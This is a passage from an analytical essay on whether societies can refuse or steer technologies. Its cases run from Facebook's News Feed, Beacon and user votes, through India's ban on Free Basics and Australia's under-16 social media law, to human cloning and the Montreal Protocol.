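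This inference from use to preference, which economists call revealed preference, is weak here for the same reason as in the student experiment. A student whose breakup now appears on all her friends' home pages has reason to check the feed whether or not she is glad it exists, and ignoring it won't bring back the old arrangement. Students also return to campus in September, and Adweek noted that the number of visitors had fallen since August. Many of the protesters probably did come to like the feed, but Facebook did not need to find out whether they had, as long as they kept coming back.

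Facebook launched Beacon in November 2007 to show users' friends what the users did on other websites, including what they bought. Zuckerberg admitted in Facebook's *Announcement* (2007) that if someone forgot to decline, Beacon still published the item. The campaign group MoveOn.org started a petition, and by early December the petition group had 68,000 members, about 0.12% of Facebook's 57 million users. Fortune (2007) thought this was not many but enough to send a clear signal. As a share of users, the News Feed protest was nearly 80 times as large.

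Yet the Beacon protesters won much more. After more than 50,000 people signed a petition, Facebook changed the system so that it published nothing without a user's approval, according to *Facebook Lets Users Darken Beacon* (Boulton, 2007). About a week later, Zuckerberg apologized and let users turn Beacon off completely. But other sites could still send Facebook information about people who had opted out, and users had only Zuckerberg's word that the company would not store it, according to InternetNews' *Facebook Apologizes For Beacon Blunders*.

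The most likely reason for the difference is that Facebook could not run Beacon on its own. It relied on retailers to pass on what their customers did. ClickZ's *Facebook Defangs Beacon to Appease Privacy-Wary Users* reported that one of them, Overstock.com, withdrew because it feared that customers had broadcast their purchases unintentionally. Most other partners seem to have changed nothing that week, but Facebook was selling a new kind of advertising and had reason to worry that more would leave. News Feed depended only on Facebook's own users, who kept opening the site.

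### Facebook's three votes

In both disputes, Zuckerberg decided which complaints to accept. In 2009 Facebook gave its users a formal vote. That February, 150,000 people joined a group against its new terms of service, according to EPIC's *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012). EPIC, a privacy organization, was also preparing a complaint to the FTC. Facebook restored the old terms, rewrote the new ones with advice from users and experts, and put them to a vote, according to EPIC's *Facebook Seeks Vote on Site Governance* (2009).

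Facebook also set rules for later changes. It would publish each proposal for comment, much as US federal agencies do, and hold a vote if at least 7,000 people commented, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Voters Approve New TOS* (2009). The result would bind the company only if more than 30% of active users voted. Facebook held three votes under this system.

| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
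|---|---|---|---|
| Users | about 200 million | over 900 million | over 1 billion |
| Votes cast | over 650,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Turnout | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Votes needed to bind Facebook | 60 million | 270 million | 300 million |
| Voters' choice | 74% for the new documents | 87% for the existing ones | 88% for the existing ones |
| Facebook's decision | adopted the new documents | adopted the new documents | adopted the new documents and ended voting |

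In 2009 voters agreed with management, and Facebook said it would ignore the 30% threshold and treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did*. In 2012 voters twice rejected management's proposals, and both times Facebook applied the threshold and went ahead. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reproduces the company's June announcement that it would adopt the changes that day.

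The December vote was partly about whether to keep user votes. On November 21, the day before Thanksgiving, Facebook proposed to replace them with a seven-day comment period, webcasts and a way to put questions to its chief privacy officer. It argued that the rule that 7,000 comments triggered a vote had led to many poor comments, according to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012). The proposals would also let Facebook share users' information with affiliates such as Instagram, which it had just bought.

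Of the 668,872 people who voted, 589,141 wanted to keep the existing rules. They would have prevailed only if some 300 million people had voted, about 450 times as many as did and more than twice the number who had voted in the US presidential election a month earlier. In *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage, Facebook's vice president for communications and public policy, thanked users for participating and announced that the new rules would take effect that day.

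### Whether users were indifferent or the design was bad

ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) concluded that many users didn't care about the right to vote. That conclusion has some support, because Facebook did publicize the votes. In 2009 it put messages at the top of everyone's profile, according to Adweek's *Facebook Governance Results*, and used 60 million impressions of its own advertising space. In December 2012 it emailed users about the vote, yet turnout would have fallen a third short of even a 0.1% threshold.

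Critics blamed the design of the vote. The Los Angeles Times estimated that a user in 2009 needed an hour to work out how the new documents differed from the old ones. Julius Harper, a founder of the protest group that February, told the Associated Press (2009) that not everyone had known about the vote. Before it ended, researchers called it "democracy theatre", according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*. Facebook said it would consider lowering the threshold, but it still required 30% in 2012, when it had five times as many users. EPIC objected that the threshold and the one-week voting period were hard to meet, as Weiss (2012) reported in *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*. Dash (2012), in *Facebook makes it official*, called the votes "sham elections" that the company had never promoted, though this was unfair to the 2009 vote.

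The critics have the better argument. Low turnout is poor evidence that users were indifferent, because the vote's design would have kept away even those who cared. Someone who hated the December proposals faced an hour's reading, with practically no chance that 300 million other people would vote too.

The News Feed protest is also evidence that users were not indifferent. It drew more people in three days than any of the three votes did in about a week, when Facebook had less than a hundredth as many users as in December 2012. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because joining a group takes one click. But the students objected to something they had just seen on their own screens, whereas the votes were about legal documents. Facebook never asked its users to vote on a feature like News Feed or on whether to buy Instagram.

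The 88% doesn't reliably measure what users wanted either, because people with strong objections are more likely to vote. A survey of a few thousand randomly chosen users would have been a better guide, and the company could not have dismissed it for low turnout.

The votes never stopped anything Facebook's management wanted, so they gave users no real voice in the company. Users' comments had a little more effect. Schrage said that the comments, along with discussions with regulators, had led to clearer wording on affiliates and privacy controls. Users had some influence over how Facebook described its policies, but the company still decided the policies themselves.

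### How India's regulator refused Free Basics

Facebook's Free Basics service let people who could not afford the internet open a selection of websites, including Facebook, for free on their phones. In India, Facebook offered it through the phone company Reliance Communications. Critics, including leading Indian technology entrepreneurs, said it violated net neutrality, the principle that no website should be cheaper or easier to reach than another. They had already criticized a similar plan by another phone company, Airtel, according to The Week.

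On December 9, 2015, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) asked the public whether phone companies should be allowed to charge different prices for data depending on the website or app. It halted Facebook's Free Basics in the meantime. Facebook responded with an email campaign and full-page newspaper advertisements, NDTV reported. Supporters could send TRAI a ready-made message by clicking a button or leaving a missed call.

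TRAI received about 2.4 million comments. Its *Comments received from the stakeholders towards the Consultation Paper* (2016) counted 1.35 million through an address that Facebook had set up for its campaign and another 544,000 through Facebook's own email domain. About 484,000 came through forums such as Save the Internet, which opposed the plan. Facebook's channels therefore supplied about 79% of the comments, and the great majority of those supported Free Basics, so Facebook would have won easily if TRAI had decided by counting comments.

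TRAI refused to treat the comments as votes. It complained to Facebook that the campaign was turning a consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll", according to AFP's *Indian regulator slams Facebook in row over free Internet* (2016). Most of the campaign's messages asked TRAI to save Free Basics without answering its questions. The Save the Internet comments were also mostly templates, but they generally answered the questions. Facebook replied that it had tried to cooperate and had drafted an email using the exact wording of TRAI's questions.

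TRAI then held an open discussion on January 21, took further comments for four days, and announced its decision on February 8. TRAI's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* barred phone companies from charging different prices for data according to its content, or from signing any agreement that had this effect, except in emergencies. A company that broke the rule would have to pay 50,000 rupees a day, up to 5 million rupees (about $74,000 at the time). That is a small sum for a phone company, but TRAI could also order the company to withdraw the offer.

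TRAI accepted that free access to a few sites might bring more people online, but it had two main objections. Most Indians were not yet connected, so whoever chose the free sites would shape what new users knew of the internet. TRAI also doubted that people who could not afford data would move on to the full internet, as supporters predicted. The second objection is weaker, since some people might find the money once they had seen what they were missing. TRAI also considered the argument that large, established companies could get their sites included much more easily than small ones.

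An article in The Hans India (2016) took the response to the consultation as a sign that the Indian public was able and willing to engage in policy. That is partly true, since nearly half a million people sent comments that mostly addressed the questions. But TRAI ruled against what most of the comments asked for. Some people who could not afford the internet may well have used the missed-call option, because it needed only a phone, and TRAI had little way of knowing what they thought beyond the template. NDTV reported that TRAI's adviser Agneshwar Sen questioned why a platform should decide what people see free, asking, "are they the guys to decide it for you". One could ask the same about TRAI, but unlike the platform, it acted under a law passed by an elected parliament, published its reasons and let both sides answer each other.

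The decision was a collective choice, though not a popular vote. A public body considered the question while the outcome was still open and used its power to refuse.

### China's block and America's merger reviews

China refused Facebook more completely, blocking the site in 2009, and Chinese services such as Weibo and WeChat grew up in its place. This is strong evidence that a large country could keep Facebook out and still build a successful technology industry. But the government that made this decision censors the press and holds no competitive national elections. Ordinary Chinese people had no procedure for approving or reversing the block, so it is not an example of the public having a say.

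The Chinese case also gives some support to the view that social media was bound to spread. The government kept out an American company, but hundreds of millions of Chinese people joined social platforms anyway. Neither China nor India tested whether a country could do without them.

In the United States, the FTC approved Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, then sued the company in 2020, claiming the purchases had protected a monopoly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the first complaint in 2021 because the FTC had not properly supported that claim, but let an amended one proceed in 2022. After a trial of more than six weeks in 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta that November.

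The ruling depended heavily on the date at which the judge measured the market. By 2025 Meta was competing with TikTok and YouTube, and its apps accounted for only about 30% of the time people spent on these services. Even with YouTube excluded, the FTC's own expert put Meta's share at 54%, below the 65% that courts have generally required to find a monopoly. But the judge accepted that apps for keeping up with friends "may have been a market unto themselves" in 2012, 2014 or 2020, in a passage quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The FTC might therefore have had a much stronger case in any of those years.

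The FTC is appealing on this point, and announced the appeal on January 20, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). In May it argued that the court should have asked whether Meta was a monopoly when the FTC sued, rather than at the time of trial (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). More than two dozen state attorneys general backed the FTC (Law360). In its reply in August, Meta stressed that friends' posts had become a small part of its feeds (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October the FTC was still pressing the appeals court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

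If the FTC wins, the courts will reconsider purchases Facebook made more than a decade ago. A break-up would change who owns the apps but would not settle what they can show people or how they can make money.

### Why India could decide

TRAI banned the pricing two months after publishing its questions. TRAI (2016) said it chose a general ban over judging each price plan separately because investigations would take a lot of time and money, and because companies needed certainty. In the American case, more than thirteen years passed between the agreement to buy Instagram and the judge's ruling.

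Speed can't be the whole explanation, because the FTC also reviewed the Instagram sale before it went through, when blocking it would have been fairly simple. But in 2012 the FTC had to forecast what a two-year-old photo app might become, while TRAI could judge a type of pricing that companies already offered. TRAI also asked the public for its views, whereas American merger reviews are mostly confidential.

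TRAI had another advantage, which was that Facebook needed a phone company to give Indians free data, and TRAI already regulated what phone companies charged. In the United States, Facebook needed nobody's permission to add News Feed. Beacon is the closest American parallel to Free Basics, because there too Facebook depended on other businesses, which could withdraw. Facebook's users had much less power over it. Any of them could threaten to leave, but few would do so while their friends were still on the site, and management could see this from the page views.

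It also helped that Free Basics was new. Most Indians were not online, and few could have come to depend on the service before TRAI halted it, within weeks of the argument reaching its peak. TRAI did not try to remove Facebook itself, which would have met far more resistance because India was already one of the company's largest markets. TRAI's rule on data pricing stopped Facebook from choosing which websites poor Indians could open for free, but the company still decided what its own feed would show them once they could pay to get online.

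## Whether a society can change course once platforms are part of daily life

India's regulator stopped a service that few people yet relied on. Australia has since tried something harder, with a law meant to keep children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social media platforms. More than half of children aged 10 to 15 already had such accounts before the law took effect on December 10, 2025. No other country had tried this. In terms of the Collingridge dilemma, it is a late decision, made when change is difficult.

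Late attempts to change course can fail at several points. A government may adopt a rule that companies ignore. Companies may obey the rule while their users find another way to do the same thing. People may also change their habits and be no better off. For each attempt, we therefore need to check whether there is a rule, whether companies follow it, whether people behave differently, and whether harm has fallen.

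### What the Australian law requires

The law binds companies, so children who keep accounts and their parents do nothing illegal. Each platform must take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts, and a company that failed to do so originally risked a fine of up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million). Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* that the law does not prescribe any technology. A platform may estimate a user's age from a selfie or ask for an identity document, as long as its method is effective and proportionate.

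The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, told platforms to find and remove children's existing accounts, stop children from signing up again with a different age, and let people appeal if a platform got their age wrong, according to its *Early days, early insights* (2026). Asking users how old they are would not be enough. Before the law took effect, the regulator named ten platforms that it thought were covered: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube, X, Reddit, Kick and Twitch.

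The restriction applies to accounts, not viewing. A 13-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in, or scroll through TikTok on an older sister's phone. The law could therefore eliminate every underage account, as intended, while children spent about as much time on the platforms as before.

### The regulator's three-month survey

In March and April 2026, the eSafety Commissioner surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 who had answered the same questions just before the law took effect. The table shows the share who had their own account on a platform they had used in the previous four weeks.

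| | Nov–Dec 2025 | Mar–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube account | 33.2% | 23.3% |
| Snapchat account | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| TikTok account | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Instagram account | 21.6% | 19.3% |
| Facebook account | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| Account on any of the ten platforms | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used any of the ten, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth, but use fell by only about a twentieth. The changes for Instagram and Facebook were too small to be statistically significant.

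With no comparison group, the survey can't show how much of the change was due to the law. The children were four months older by the second survey, and since older children are more likely to have accounts, ownership would probably have risen a little without the law. That would make the law's effect larger than it looks. But some children may not have wanted to tell a government survey about accounts they weren't supposed to have, which would make the effect look too large. Three months is also a very short time to judge the law, especially as platforms were still introducing their checks.

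The regulator had released a more positive figure in June. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) reports that account ownership fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. The July survey is safer to rely on because its sample and questions are public and it followed the same children throughout.

When children who still had accounts were asked why, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 18.2% said it had guessed their age wrongly, and 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over. Few had needed a parent's help or a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. The law's limited effect in those months is therefore mostly evidence about what the companies did. It is much weaker evidence about how hard children would work to keep their accounts if platforms seriously tried to close them.

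Some children had moved to other services. They used messaging apps and online games more often than before, and the share using Pinterest, which was not on the regulator's list, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. The share using Reddit also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%, although Reddit was on the list. The share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, which even supporters of the law may find unwelcome.

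Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65.4% thought the law had not affected them. This is unsurprising, given how many were still using the platforms.

### The study that compared teenagers on either side of 16

Barnes and colleagues had a comparison group. They recruited 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect and surveyed 408 of them again about three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 had used a restricted platform in the previous week, usually through their own account. Many news reports took this to mean that the law had failed.

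Their main method relies on the cutoff at 16. A girl who turns 16 next month is much like a girl who turned 16 last month, except that the law applies only to the younger one. If the law is working, social media use should jump at the sixteenth birthday, and the size of the jump is an estimate of the law's effect. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

Only teenagers close to their sixteenth birthday are useful for this comparison, which left 49 under 16 and 38 over 16 for the analysis of daily use. The estimated gap between them was about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, so the result is consistent with a large difference either way. The researchers had planned their sample to detect a difference of 45 points. Even a simple comparison of two groups would have needed about 290 teenagers in each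 to have a good chance of detecting a fall in daily use from 80% to 70%. Barnes and colleagues say that the study was underpowered and conclude that there was "insufficient evidence" of an effect, which is a weaker claim than saying there was no effect.

The study's simpler figures are a bit more encouraging for the law. The share using social media every day fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over, so the gap grew from 2 points to 20. The law could have caused this, but there were only 100 people in the older group, and some of them had turned 16 during the study and become free to open accounts. Among 12- and 13-year-olds, daily use hardly changed.

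At 16, teenagers in most Australian states can also start learning to drive, and many leave school or move into its senior years, so their social lives may change whatever the law says about accounts. The study relied mainly on what teenagers reported about themselves, and two thirds of them lived in New South Wales. It recruited some participants through social media ads, which may have attracted families with strong feelings on the subject.

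Like the regulator, Barnes and colleagues found that platforms had made little effort to check ages. The most common check was to ask users their age, which 24% of 12- and 13-year-old users and 39% of those aged 14 and 15 remembered. Only 13% of the younger group and 27% of the older group had been asked for a selfie or other picture. Barnes and colleagues contrast this with Britain, where visits to pornographic websites fell by 30% to 50% after those sites had to check ages. British VPN subscriptions also surged, so part of that fall may be people hiding their location. Friends also make plans on social media, which gives teenagers a reason to stay that pornographic websites don't. The contrast still suggests that proper checks would have had a larger effect than Australia saw in its first three months.

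### Australia's attempt to make the companies comply

The Australian government responded in June 2026 by announcing that it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and let the commissioner demand evidence of what companies had done, including from third parties such as app stores (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). A Senate committee backed the bill in August (So, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*, 2026). By October the government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, and the responsible minister said the commissioner was "now using those powers to prepare her case" (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). Meta was also facing a new class action in Australia over alleged harm to children (de Guzman, *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children*, 2026).

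Even the doubled penalty of A$99 million is small for Meta, which at its 2024 rate earns that much from advertising in under four hours. A fine of this size would not by itself persuade a company to give up a generation of users, though a court could perhaps punish several breaches separately, and companies also care about how other governments see them.

On December 6, Meta announced that it had removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to Australians under 16 since the law began, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). The company credited "proactive AI enforcement", easier ways for parents to report accounts, and better blocks on children who try to register again. A research protocol, *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, estimates that the law would close the accounts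 of about 1,194,000 young people. Meta alone has removed more accounts than that, and the government had counted more than 5 million removals across all platforms by June. Many children must have had several accounts, or opened new ones after losing the old. The count is good evidence that Meta has acted, but the number of children who no longer have any account would be much more useful.

The law may not survive in its present form. In November, Australia's High Court heard challenges from Reddit and from the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group in Sydney. ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that the group thinks the law robs young people of their implied constitutional freedom of political communication. Noah Jones, one of the group's original plaintiffs, turned 16 before the hearing, so the law no longer covered him.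 He called it a "stepping stone" to censorship. A government lawyer told the court that the law was a modest and justified curb on political expression.

The liberal objection to a public veto applies here too, with the added difficulty that children had no say in the law. Adults did have a say, since an elected parliament passed it and 68% of parents in the regulator's survey at least somewhat supported it. The regulator has not yet asked children whether they support it.

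Other governments began to act before the results were in. Barnes and colleagues reported that by June 2026 the British government had announced a similar limit at 16, with some additional restrictions, and France's National Assembly had passed a bill setting a limit of 15, with provisions for parental consent. Slovenia, Poland, Spain, Denmark and Malaysia were considering their own versions. The News also lists Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates and New Zealand among countries that have introduced or are considering bans. This many governments would hardly be considering age limits if they thought they could not regulate the platforms, though an announcement or a vote in one chamber is not yet a law in force.

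### American juries and addictive design

In the United States, the pressure has come mainly from lawsuits. The Los Angeles jury's $6 million award against Meta and YouTube is about what Meta takes in from advertising in 20 minutes, and damages do not require a company to change its product. The verdict matters more for what it suggests about the roughly 1,600 cases then pending. If each ended in a similar award, the total would be $9.6 billion, about 6% of Meta's advertising revenue in 2024. Some plaintiffs would lose and others would sue different companies, so this total is only a rough guide to the scale of the threat.

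Meta's settlement with the states in August does require changes. One of Meta's main promises is to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram, but its own rules already excluded them. Putting teenagers into age-appropriate accounts could do more, depending on what those accounts allow. If the accounts limit notifications and endless scrolling by default, most teenagers will probably keep those limits, as people usually keep default settings. The New Mexico jury found that Meta had repeatedly lied, which is a reason to want someone outside the company to check whether it keeps its promises.

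Plaintiffs have won money and promises, but they have not established a general rule about how platforms may design their feeds. The trials also have not settled when Section 230 protects a feed's design. Meta can raise that defense again after losing at trial, so higher courts may still decide that some of these cases should never have gone to a jury.

### Europe's rules on platform design

The European Union did write a general rule. Under its Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create, including those to children and mental health, and take steps to reduce them. They must also offer a version of their recommendations not based on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta would be several billion dollars.

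The Commission's dealings with TikTok illustrate why timing matters. In April 2024, TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that let users earn points for watching videos and exchange the points for rewards such as gift cards. The Commission opened proceedings that month and threatened to suspend the rewards program. TikTok paused it within days, and by August had made a binding commitment not to bring it back anywhere in the EU.

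The ordinary TikTok feed has been far harder to regulate. In February 2024, two months before the dispute over rewards, the Commission opened an investigation that covered the feed's addictive design. It took two years to reach even a preliminary finding that TikTok was breaking the law. The Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations, and suggested that TikTok might have to change the basic design of its service. A preliminary finding leaves the company free to dispute the evidence or offer changes.

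The same regulator, using the same law against the same company, needed about four months to remove a new feature and two years to reach a provisional view of an established one. The first case was simpler, since paying people to watch videos is easy to challenge. But TikTok also had little to lose by giving up the rewards program, whereas the feed is most of its product. India's quick halt to Free Basics fits the same pattern.

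In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the same act, partly because its blue checkmarks misled users about who had verified an account. The ruling addressed a design feature, but changing that feature does not affect how long people scroll.

### The law that nobody wanted to enforce

Congress went further with TikTok than Australia or Europe did. In April 2024, large majorities in both houses passed a law that gave the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025 to sell it or have it barred from American app stores. Members worried that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or influence what they saw. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline, accepting the concern about data. So the First Amendment allows some laws that could close a platform, at least when a foreign adversary controls it.

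TikTok went dark in the United States on the evening of January 18 and came back the next day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised not to enforce the deadline. On January 20 he ordered the Justice Department to hold off for 75 days, and he extended the delay several times, although the law allowed only one extension, and only if a sale was well advanced. Joe Biden's administration had not wanted to enforce the deadline on its last day in office either. The sale closed in January 2026, a year late. A group of mostly American investors took control of the US business, and ByteDance kept just under 20%.

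The law worked in a narrow sense, because the ownership changed. But the case is also the best evidence that a very popular platform can become too much a part of daily life to close. Congress had voted to close the app if necessary, and the Supreme Court had unanimously agreed that it could, yet neither president was willing to take the app away from some 170 million Americans. As the ban approached, many users signed up for Xiaohongshu, another Chinese app, which suggests that a real closure would have moved much of the activity elsewhere.

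That comparison is limited because Congress preferred a sale from the beginning, and many people who disliked TikTok's feed did not object to who owned the app. The law also allowed the new owners to run a feed that kept users watching for as long as possible.

| | Rule adopted | Companies complied | Behavior changed | Harm fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's age limit | Yes, in force since 2025 | Partly, with weak age checks at first | Fewer accounts, almost as much use | No sign of it after three months |
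| US design lawsuits | Terms for Meta, no general rule | Promised in August 2026 | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, adopted in 2022 | TikTok dropped a new feature; its main feed is much harder | No clear evidence | No clear evidence |
| US TikTok law | Yes, passed in 2024 | Yes, a year late | Little reason to expect it | Depends on how data are handled |

Governments have adopted rules. They have been most successful at getting a company to comply when it only had to change its owners or drop an experiment and could otherwise carry on much as before. No case has yet produced good evidence that people are better off.

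### Slow correction, as with tobacco

An optimist could say that it is too early to expect such evidence. In 1965, the year after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, about 42% of American adults smoked, according to the government's National Health Interview Survey. In 1974, after warning labels and a ban on broadcast advertising, about 37% still did. By 2022 it was about 12%. An evaluation three months after the first warning labels would have found no effect, and even one after nine years might have disappointed people.

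The Australian government has compared its social media age limit to minimum drinking-age laws, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison is a fair defense of imperfect rules, since many teenagers drink anyway and few people conclude that shops should be allowed to sell them beer. It is weaker on enforcement, because shop assistants usually ask for identification.

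The best evidence for this reading is that children's ideas about what is normal had begun to change. Before the law, 85.1% of children in the regulator's survey thought most kids their age used social media, and three months later 74.0% did. The share who thought children without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. Fewer parents felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed. These changes are modest, and publicity about the law may account for some of them. But if fear of missing out keeps many people on a platform, as the student experiment suggests, each child who leaves makes it slightly easier for the next one to leave. Granovetter's model would then apply in reverse, and a decline that began slowly could speed up. When smokers quit, the effect on other smokers is much weaker.

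Barnes and colleagues think the full effects may take a decade to appear and may be greatest for children who have not yet started using social media. Under the law, a child who turned 10 in the week it began cannot have an account until December 2031. Taking an app away from a 15-year-old whose friends all use it is much harder than delaying it for a child who has never had it.

### Correction that comes too late

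A pessimist would point out that tobacco policy had advantages that platform policy lacks. The link between smoking and lung cancer was strong and well established, whereas researchers still dispute how much harm social media does to the average teenager. Governments could tax cigarettes, and each price rise discouraged some smoking. Cigarettes also changed little between 1965 and 1990, while a platform can redesign its feed every few weeks, so a rule about autoplay may be out of date before a court interprets it.

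The substitution in Australia also fits this reading. Girls in the regulator's survey used social media as often as before and messaged more. If better age checks merely push children towards logged-out viewing, borrowed phones and apps not yet listed, the law will have changed who holds the accounts but done little to change how children spend their evenings.

For children, though, the pessimists are drawing a conclusion from a law that has barely been tested. Half of the children who kept accounts had never been asked to confirm their age. Companies may have resisted the law, or the regulator may have been slow to enforce it, but neither would show that children are too attached to the platforms for an enforced limit to work.

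The pessimists have a better case about adults. Tobacco policy aimed to reduce smoking at every age, but none of these four attempts aims to reduce the number of adults on social media. The one law that could have closed a platform for everyone led to a sale instead. In practice, societies have stopped asking whether adults should live with large advertising-funded platforms and now argue over who should own them, how they should be designed and how old their users should be. This may be because adults mostly want to keep the platforms, and it may also be because politicians do not want to test whether they do.

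### What would decide between the readings

The next Australian results should be much more informative than the first. The eSafety Commissioner planned two surveys with larger samples, one for November and December 2026 and another a year later. The regulator's two-year study will also cover mental health and exposure to online harms (eSafety Commissioner's *Social media age restrictions evaluation*). Barnes and colleagues planned a follow-up for December 2026.

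The first figure to check is the share of under-16s whom platforms have required to prove their age with more than a typed-in birthday. Unless that share is high, continued use is weak evidence of how embedded the platforms are in children's lives. If the share rises to nine in ten and about eight in ten children still use the platforms, the pessimists will have been right about this kind of law. If use falls substantially once platforms require such proof, and falls most among 10- to 12-year-olds, the optimists will have strong evidence.

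Researchers should also track what teenagers do when they turn 16. If almost everyone joins within weeks and soon uses the apps as heavily as earlier cohorts did, the law will have delayed the habit without weakening it. The delay could still be worthwhile if younger children are more easily harmed.

Researchers cannot tell from Australia alone whether harm has fallen, but other countries' laws may provide a comparison. If Britain enforces a minimum age of 16 and France a minimum age of 15, for example, 15-year-olds will be covered in Britain but not in France. Researchers could then compare how 15-year-olds' mental health changes in each country relative to that of 17-year-olds in the same country, whom neither law covers. This method would have the weaknesses of the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges, since the two countries differ in many other ways. But if several countries'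 laws start on different dates, a coincidence in any one country would matter less.

The companies already have the most useful data for the design rules. Meta can turn off autoplay or notifications for a random group of teenagers and see within weeks how their use changes, as it once tested Facebook without ads. A settlement or a regulator could require such tests and let outside researchers see the results. If teenagers used the version without these features less and slept better, governments would have a reason to require it everywhere. If they spent the saved time on a competitor's app, a rule would have to cover every platform to help much.

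## How often societies have steered other technologies

Most social media laws are too new for anyone to know their effects, but older technologies have longer records. We can use those records to test a claim that was once popular in Silicon Valley. Karpf's *the myth of technological inevitability* quotes Andy Grove of the chipmaker Intel, who said in 1998, "Whatever can be done, will be done." The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a more careful version, which Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* calls the technology completion conjecture. It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them.

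A fifty-year ban can't refute this conjecture, which is about what people will be able to do in the very long run and leaves open how widely they will do it. But a country that keeps a technology out for that long has still decided that two generations will live without it. So for each technology, it helps to know who decided, at what stage, how, and whether the decision lasted.

### Human cloning

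In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Human reproductive cloning would use a similar method to make a baby with the genes of an existing person. President Clinton stopped federal funding for such research, and Karpf recounts how writers in the technology magazine WIRED spent the next five years arguing that this was futile. A February 2001 cover story predicted that someone would clone a human within 12 months. The president of one cloning company told the magazine that it had surely happened already, because it was "too bloody easy". Twenty-five years later, nobody has cloned a human, according to *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026).

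International law did little to hold back human reproductive cloning. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes how France and Germany asked the UN in 2001 for a binding treaty against it. The talks stalled because some governments also wanted to outlaw cloning embryos for stem cells, while others wanted to pursue it. After four years, the General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). A working group at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, then recommended a treaty in 2008, backed away in 2009 and recommended one again in 2010. UNESCO dropped the matter in 2011.

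Many national governments went further and banned human cloning, though the US Congress never did. Karpf also points to practical obstacles. A university team would have had to lie to its ethics board, and everyone on it would have risked being fired. The procedure was also unreliable, having taken 277 attempts to produce one sheep.

People disagree about whether human cloning is a case of restraint. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) includes it among valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. Sandberg thinks the ban held only because very few people wanted a clone. He is probably closer to the truth, since infertile couples already had other treatments and animal cloning often ended in failed pregnancies. But demand depended partly on the law, because investors had little reason to improve a procedure they could not sell in most rich countries.

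Gene editing of embryos is a harder test because many parents might want a healthier child. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies, and he went to prison for the experiment. Four years later, Grace observed that countries were barely pursuing the technique, although they had no explicit agreement to avoid it.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Governments acted on cloning before it had any customers, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had been in people's kitchens for decades before governments restricted them. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators from the 1930s, and later in spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Many American shoppers stopped buying spray cans, and in 1978 the US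 government banned CFCs in most spray cans.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments then tightened the treaty twice. By 1996, industrial countries had almost completely stopped producing CFCs, 22 years after scientists first warned that the chemicals could damage the ozone layer. Developing countries followed by 2010.

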